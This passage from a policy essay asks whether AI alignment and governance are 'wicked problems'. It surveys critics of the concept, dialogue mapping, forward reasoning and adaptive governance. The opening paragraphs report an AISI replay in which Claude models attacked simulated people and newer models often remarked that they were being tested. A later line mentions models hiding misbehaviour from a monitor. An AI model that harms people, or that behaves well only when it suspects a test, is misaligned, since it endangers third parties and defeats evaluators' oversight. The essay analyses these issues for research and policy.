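This is evidence that the model was not simply mistaken. It is not conclusive, because the people in the replay really were simulated, and a model that treated them as simulated would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues still advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Evaluators can also separate the remaining explanations by changing one factor in the simulation and keeping the others the same, a kind of controlled test that Rittel and Webber thought planners could not have.

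The same method could help settle some of the remaining disagreement. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But further experiments could not settle how much risk to strangers a public body may accept to discover a model's dangerous abilities before criminals do.

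### Is wickedness a sound category?

Some critics think the concept is too confused to be worth applying to anything. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, argued that Rittel and Webber contrasted social problems with a caricature of science. Natural scientists also work on problems that are hard to define and have no clear test. Climate scientists, for example, disagree about how to model the warming that a given rise in carbon dioxide will eventually cause, and their technical choices have political consequences. If Arrhenius and Roussos are right, a vague research question in alignment may show only that alignment research is a young science.

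They also objected that Rittel and Webber had written off the social sciences. Poverty was one of the main examples in the 1973 paper, and in 2019 Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee shared the Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce it. Their work is a good reply to the claim that solutions to social problems have no test. An experiment can show whether a programme keeps more children in school, just as AISI's replay can show how a model behaves in a given situation. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people judge solutions by different values, because an experiment cannot determine whether a government should spend its money on schools or clinics.

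Their other complaint was that the ten properties are a mix of truisms, general features of decision-making and confused points. Depending on how broadly the properties are read, either every social problem is wicked or almost none are. They concluded that "wicked" is a dramatic label with no clear conditions for its use. The AI literature gives this conclusion some support, since Hendrycks based the label on complexity and Doker based it partly on the technology's resistance to control.

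Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further in *Problematizing "Wickedness"* (2019) and rejected the concept altogether. In their view, a problem is intractable because of the political distance between the people arguing about it, not because of anything in the problem itself. By that reasoning, limits on military AI would be hard to negotiate mainly because rival states distrust each other. Close allies could settle the same technical questions quickly. Turnbull and Hoppe thought that people make progress on such problems by breaking them into smaller questions and finding partial answers.

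Defenders of the concept have replied that wickedness comes in degrees. The policy scholar Brian Head proposed in 2008 that wicked problems combine high levels of complexity, uncertainty and divergence (differences in people's values and perspectives). A problem can be high in one of these and low in another.

The planet-centred paper offers a similar diagnostic, based on whether people understand how a system works and whether they agree on what they want from it. Pointing a wind farm's turbines in the best direction meets both conditions. AI cameras that watch for poachers work as intended, but they also record local people, who may not want conservation done this way. Most people want coral reefs to recover, but nobody can reliably predict how the reefs will respond to restoration. AI-driven farming meets neither condition, because its long-term effects are unclear and large agricultural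 companies and smallholders want different things from it.

By this standard, making an AI system meet a stated target is like restoring a reef, because the aim is fixed but people don't know how to achieve it. Choosing the target is more like the camera dispute, since people would disagree even if they could predict exactly what each choice would do. Much of governance resembles the farming case, but not all of it. For example, nearly everyone wants to stop AI systems from helping terrorists make biological weapons, and they disagree mostly about how to do it.

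The two questions come from earlier work by Matthijs Hisschemöller and Hoppe. Hoppe does not believe that a sliding scale rescues the concept. He has a point, because calling a problem wicked adds little once someone has explained that knowledge is poor and aims conflict. The scale is still more useful than a simple yes or no. Experiments like AISI's could gradually make the engineers' task more like pointing wind turbines, but the choice of target would become that simple only if people who now want different things came to agree.

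## What does the framing imply for research and policy, and does it help?

### Understand first, or act first?

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who was recruiting researchers for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, advised most people who wanted to work on AI strategy to wait, and meanwhile to build their skills and get into positions of influence. He argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) that the important questions were so entangled that only a few people with a rare talent could make progress on them. Once those few had produced clearer questions, other researchers could study them, which would lead to policy recommendations, and many more people could go into governments and companies to carry out those recommendations.

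Flynn's main reason for caution was path dependence, the way early decisions narrow the choices available later. A legislature that has just passed a law is unlikely to pass the opposite one, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He could think of only three or four recommendations that were safe to make to governments, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

Gruetzemacher replied that this advice could cause the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent. Some of the people the field turned away would carry on anyway, without guidance or proper peer review, and their mistakes could end up in policies that are hard to change. He wanted the field to support newcomers and include them in its discussions. His reply was a little unfair to Flynn, who had told people to stay involved and to try an entangled question for themselves.

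A commenter on the post made a stronger objection in September 2017, and was already calling AI strategy "replete with wicked problems". The commenter argued that governments will make policy on AI whether or not careful strategists advise them. If the strategists hold back, less careful people will have more influence and will make the decisions that are hard to change.

The order of the plan is also a problem if AI governance is wicked. Rittel and Webber argued that no one can understand a wicked problem before acting on it. On their view, researchers would discover many of the questions by proposing policies and finding out who objects.

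The field has since grown, though the disentangling is unfinished. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), a career review, said the key questions had still not been formalised and warned that it is easy to make things worse by accident. But there is now much more practical policy work to do. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, once a standard reference for newcomers, now has a notice that it is probably outdated and directs US citizens to a newer guide to working in US AI policy. The EU has passed its AI Act and the UK has set up AISI, although researchers still disagree about the overall strategy. Flynn no longer endorses his post. The commenter was right that governments would not wait, but nobody can tell whether waiting would have produced better laws.

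### Mapping an argument

If people have to work out the problem and the solution together, they need a way to keep track of the argument. Gruetzemacher recommended dialogue mapping, a technique Jeff Conklin set out in a 2006 book. The technique uses a notation that Rittel helped develop around 1970. As a group talks, a facilitator maps the discussion on a screen everyone can see. The map contains questions, positions that answer them, and arguments for and against each position. Anything on the map can prompt a new question, which gets its own branch.

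As an invented illustration, suppose that regulators, AI developers and outside critics meet to discuss a mandatory pause. The threshold is a model that can do most of an AI company's research without help. Part of their map might look like this:

- Question: Should developers have to pause when a model reaches the threshold?
  - Position: Yes, the law should require it.
    - For: Competitors would have to stop too, so no company would lose by being careful.
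    - Against: Developers in other countries could carry on.
  - Position: No, each company should decide for itself.
    - For: The company knows its own model best.
    - Against: A company in a close race has a strong reason to decide that its model is below the threshold.
      - New question: Who should measure whether a model has reached the threshold?

The new question came from an objection to voluntary pauses, but it matters just as much for a legally required one, since somebody has to do the measuring in either case. The group might agree on independent testing while still disagreeing about the pause. They might also discover that some of them meant stopping training and others meant delaying release. The map helps people avoid repeating themselves and shows when they are answering different questions, but it does not settle which position is right.

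Gruetzemacher also wanted a digital version open to all of humanity, which an intergovernmental agency or a body like the Partnership on AI could run. This would be much harder, because a facilitator can't ask millions of people what they meant, as she could in a meeting. AI agents could also flood an open platform with comments, just as they could a public consultation.

Wider participation does not always improve discussion, either. *Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017), a review of ways to govern wicked problems, cites a study of wildlife management in Sweden, where the government had moved decisions to the local level and given interested groups a bigger part in them. The discussions got worse, although such reforms are supposed to build trust and a shared view of the problem.

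### Policies that gather support

Dialogue mapping helps people argue about a policy, but it does not help the policy survive a change of government. For climate change, Levin and colleagues proposed a method called applied forward reasoning. The analyst takes a possible policy and reasons forward about who would benefit from it, who would defend it and what they would want next. The analyst then asks what would make the policy hard to reverse from the start, what would strengthen its support over time, and what would bring more people under it. Levin and colleagues considered the first question useful and the other two essential.

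One of their examples was the carbon tax that British Columbia introduced in 2008. The province used the revenue to cut other taxes and shared some of it with municipalities and school boards that had promised to become carbon neutral. These bodies would lose income if a later government repealed the tax. The province kept the tax for almost 17 years but abolished it for consumers in April 2025, so even a well-designed policy of this kind may not last.

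Levin and colleagues opposed "big bang" policies that require everyone to change at once. Such policies usually fail to win enough support, and those that pass can shock people into resisting them. Benjamin Cashore, a co-author, has since described the aim as finding policy levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse", according to the International Public Policy Association.

Gruetzemacher recommended the method for AI but did not use it to design a policy. A legal duty to report serious AI incidents might be a candidate. It would cost companies fairly little at first. They would hire staff to do the reporting, insurers would start to use the data, and companies that already reported would want their rivals to do the same. These groups would then have a reason to oppose repeal.

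The same process can entrench a weak rule, as Levin and colleagues warned. BP and Shell supported emissions trading early and helped shape it, but later lobbied against EU fuel rules that threatened their main business. AI companies might likewise welcome a reporting duty but fight any limit on what they can build.

Gradual policies may also be too slow for AI. In the United States, small provisions that followed from the Endangered Species Act of 1973 eventually changed how the government managed forests in the Pacific Northwest, but not until the 1990s. If AGI is only a few years away, as Legg expects, a policy that needs twenty years to gather support will come too late. If longer forecasts are right, it could still work.

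### Settling for good enough

Gruetzemacher also borrowed a distinction from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, who thought people can deal with a problem successfully in three ways. They can solve it by finding the best possible outcome, resolve it by finding one that is good enough, or dissolve it by changing the situation so that the choice no longer matters. The online shop with the AI refund agent could solve its problem by calculating the refund limit that saves it the most money, resolve it by choosing a limit that keeps its losses tolerable, or dissolve it by automatically refunding every return made within 30 days, so that the agent has nothing to decide.

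His advice was to focus effort on the problems that affect many others and to satisfice elsewhere, which means accepting answers that are good enough. This is sensible for refund limits but less useful for catastrophic risks, because people who disagree about how much risk to accept will also disagree about what is good enough.

Marchant applied satisficing to a whole system of governance. He proposed combining several imperfect tools and trying to offset the flaws of each. For example, lawsuits can compensate victims but usually come after the harm. Tests before release can prevent some harm, but they miss whatever the testers did not think of.

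Some evidence supports dividing the work among several institutions. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the US government brought much of its crisis management into one new department. Studies that Daviter cites found that the department's focus on terrorism drew staff and money away from other emergencies and left the country less prepared for them. But a mix of tools is only safer if they fail for different reasons. If the courts, the regulator and the insurers all rely on what an AI company discloses, all three can fail when the company conceals a single fact.

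Doker called for adaptive governance, in which governments plan to review and revise their rules as the technology changes. She wanted them to start before AGI exists, with oversight bodies and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. In her view, waiting for a complete framework would guarantee failure. *Designing Law to Enable Adaptive Governance of Modern Wicked Problems* (2020), which deals with large social and ecological systems, similarly argues that the law should leave space for local innovation and private governance, while government steers and oversees them.

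Sandboxes would give regulators experience they can't get from reading company reports. However, lessons from today's systems may not apply to much more capable ones, which is Yudkowsky's worry about alignment. Making rules easier to revise also makes them easier to weaken. The European Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules was also an adaptation, and whether it was a good one depends on what people want from the Act.

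### Reversible steps and deliberate lock-in

Doker's advice to keep revising the rules is hard to reconcile with her argument that every attempt to regulate AGI is one-shot. If she is right, a government that keeps revising its rules may add new damage to the old. Daviter notes that step-by-step adjustment may be a bad strategy where it means accepting irreversible harm. It also requires people to notice their mistakes, and some of the scholars he cites doubt that the results of a policy on a wicked problem ever become clear enough for that.

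An obvious reply is to prefer steps that people can undo. The commenter on Flynn's post argued that reversible mistakes are worth making early, because people can learn from them before the consequences become more severe. This gives AI developers a usable rule for ordering their steps. For example, a company can offer a new model through its own servers first and release it for download later, but it can't recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

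As the commenter admitted, people may not know in advance which steps are reversible. A company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, but hospitals or schools may already have reorganised their work around it.

There is a deeper conflict with applied forward reasoning, which looks for policies that are hard to undo. One compromise is to lock in a procedure and leave its details open. Levin and colleagues pointed out that officials can change a policy's technical settings much more easily than its goals. A law could therefore make independent testing of AI models permanent and require the testing body to update the tests every year.

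This compromise still requires agreement on what to make permanent. Levin and colleagues could defend binding future governments because climate scientists had identified the problem and there was broad agreement on keeping warming below 2°C. AI has no comparable target. A government that binds its successors may commit them to its own misunderstanding of the problem, as Flynn feared. Lock-in is therefore easier to justify for measures that would be useful under many views of AI, such as testing and incident reporting, than for a permanent ban or subsidy that makes sense under only one.

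### Splitting off the testable parts

Another way to make progress is to separate out the parts of a problem that people can test. Daviter calls this taming and says governments do it by defining the problem to fit the expertise of an existing department or agency, then putting that body in charge. This lets them act quickly, makes clear who is responsible, and avoids a long argument about the nature of the problem.

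The drawback is that other views of the problem get ignored. When a government treats drug use as a crime and makes the police responsible for it, the police can report more arrests each year. But more arrests don't mean that drugs are doing less harm, and imprisoning so many people may do harm of its own. This is the danger behind Rittel and Webber's warning about taming a problem too early. Similarly, an AI regulator that measures how well models can hack might come to treat a low score as proof that a model is safe.

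But refusing to split the problem into parts would also be a mistake. Leech and colleagues were right that precise questions can have good answers. AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, answered questions that general debate could not have settled.

A reasonable test of a research question is whether people who disagree about the larger problem could all use the answer. For example, whether a model hides its misbehaviour from a monitor matters both to people who fear losing control of AI and to people who mainly distrust the companies that sell it. A single safety score is more dangerous because whoever calculates it has to decide how much each kind of harm counts, and readers can easily overlook that decision once they see a number.

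Automated research makes this choice more urgent, because AI progresses fastest on questions whose answers people or computers can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, but cautioned that it may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers can train a model on programming or mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no such reward for good AI policy.

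METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025, this length was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks, and that public models could reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

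In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more emphasis on the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which they called a "growing chasm". The two accounts are compatible, since AI can get better at both kinds of task while the gap widens. If it widens, the engineers' part of alignment could advance much faster than the choice of what AI systems should aim for. Funders would also be tempted to favour checkable questions because AI can answer them cheaply, which would encourage premature taming.

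If the gap closes, AI could help with the open-ended work too, for example by finding objections that a group had missed. But a task can be hard to score without being wicked. An AI system might write a better analysis of a mandatory pause than any human expert, and people would still disagree about how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Kapoor and his co-authors expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience suits a wicked problem because people can prepare to recover from a cyberattack or a failed system without first agreeing on what the problem of AI is.

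### An excuse for doing nothing?

The political scientists Allan McConnell (2017) and Guy Peters and Matthew Tarpey (2019) warned that calling a problem wicked can discourage governments from tackling it. Few politicians want to spend time and money on something that experts describe as impossible to solve. In AI, companies that oppose regulation could also use the label to argue that the problem is so complex that any particular law is premature.

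Most writers who apply the label to AI draw the opposite conclusion. Marchant and Doker both argue that governments should act with imperfect tools because perfect ones will never exist. Other scholars have redefined success. Conklin used "solution" to mean a proposal that might resolve some part of a wicked problem. The policy scholar Aaron Wildavsky, whose work Daviter discusses, thought an important measure of a policy was how quickly and easily people could detect and correct its errors.

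Judging policies by partial progress is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done, but it makes failure easier to disguise, because a government can claim some progress for almost any policy. The standard is useful only if the government sets it in advance, for example by promising that regulators will hear of every serious AI incident within three days, and then publishes how often it is met.

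There is little evidence that the framing leads to better decisions about AI. *The wicked problem of AI policy design* (2026) describes a toolkit that its designers tried with 23 technology researchers and practitioners. The participants examined existing uses of AI, listed current and likely future ones in their own fields, and drafted policy proposals together. The exercise brought out tensions and opportunities in AI policy, but that does not show that the toolkit improved the proposals.

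No study seems to have compared AI policies made with the wicked-problem framing to policies made without it. Researchers could run a small one by teaching one of two groups about wicked problems, asking both to write a policy on the same question, and counting the serious objections each group anticipated. But judges would have to agree on what a good policy should achieve before they could decide which group had written the better one.
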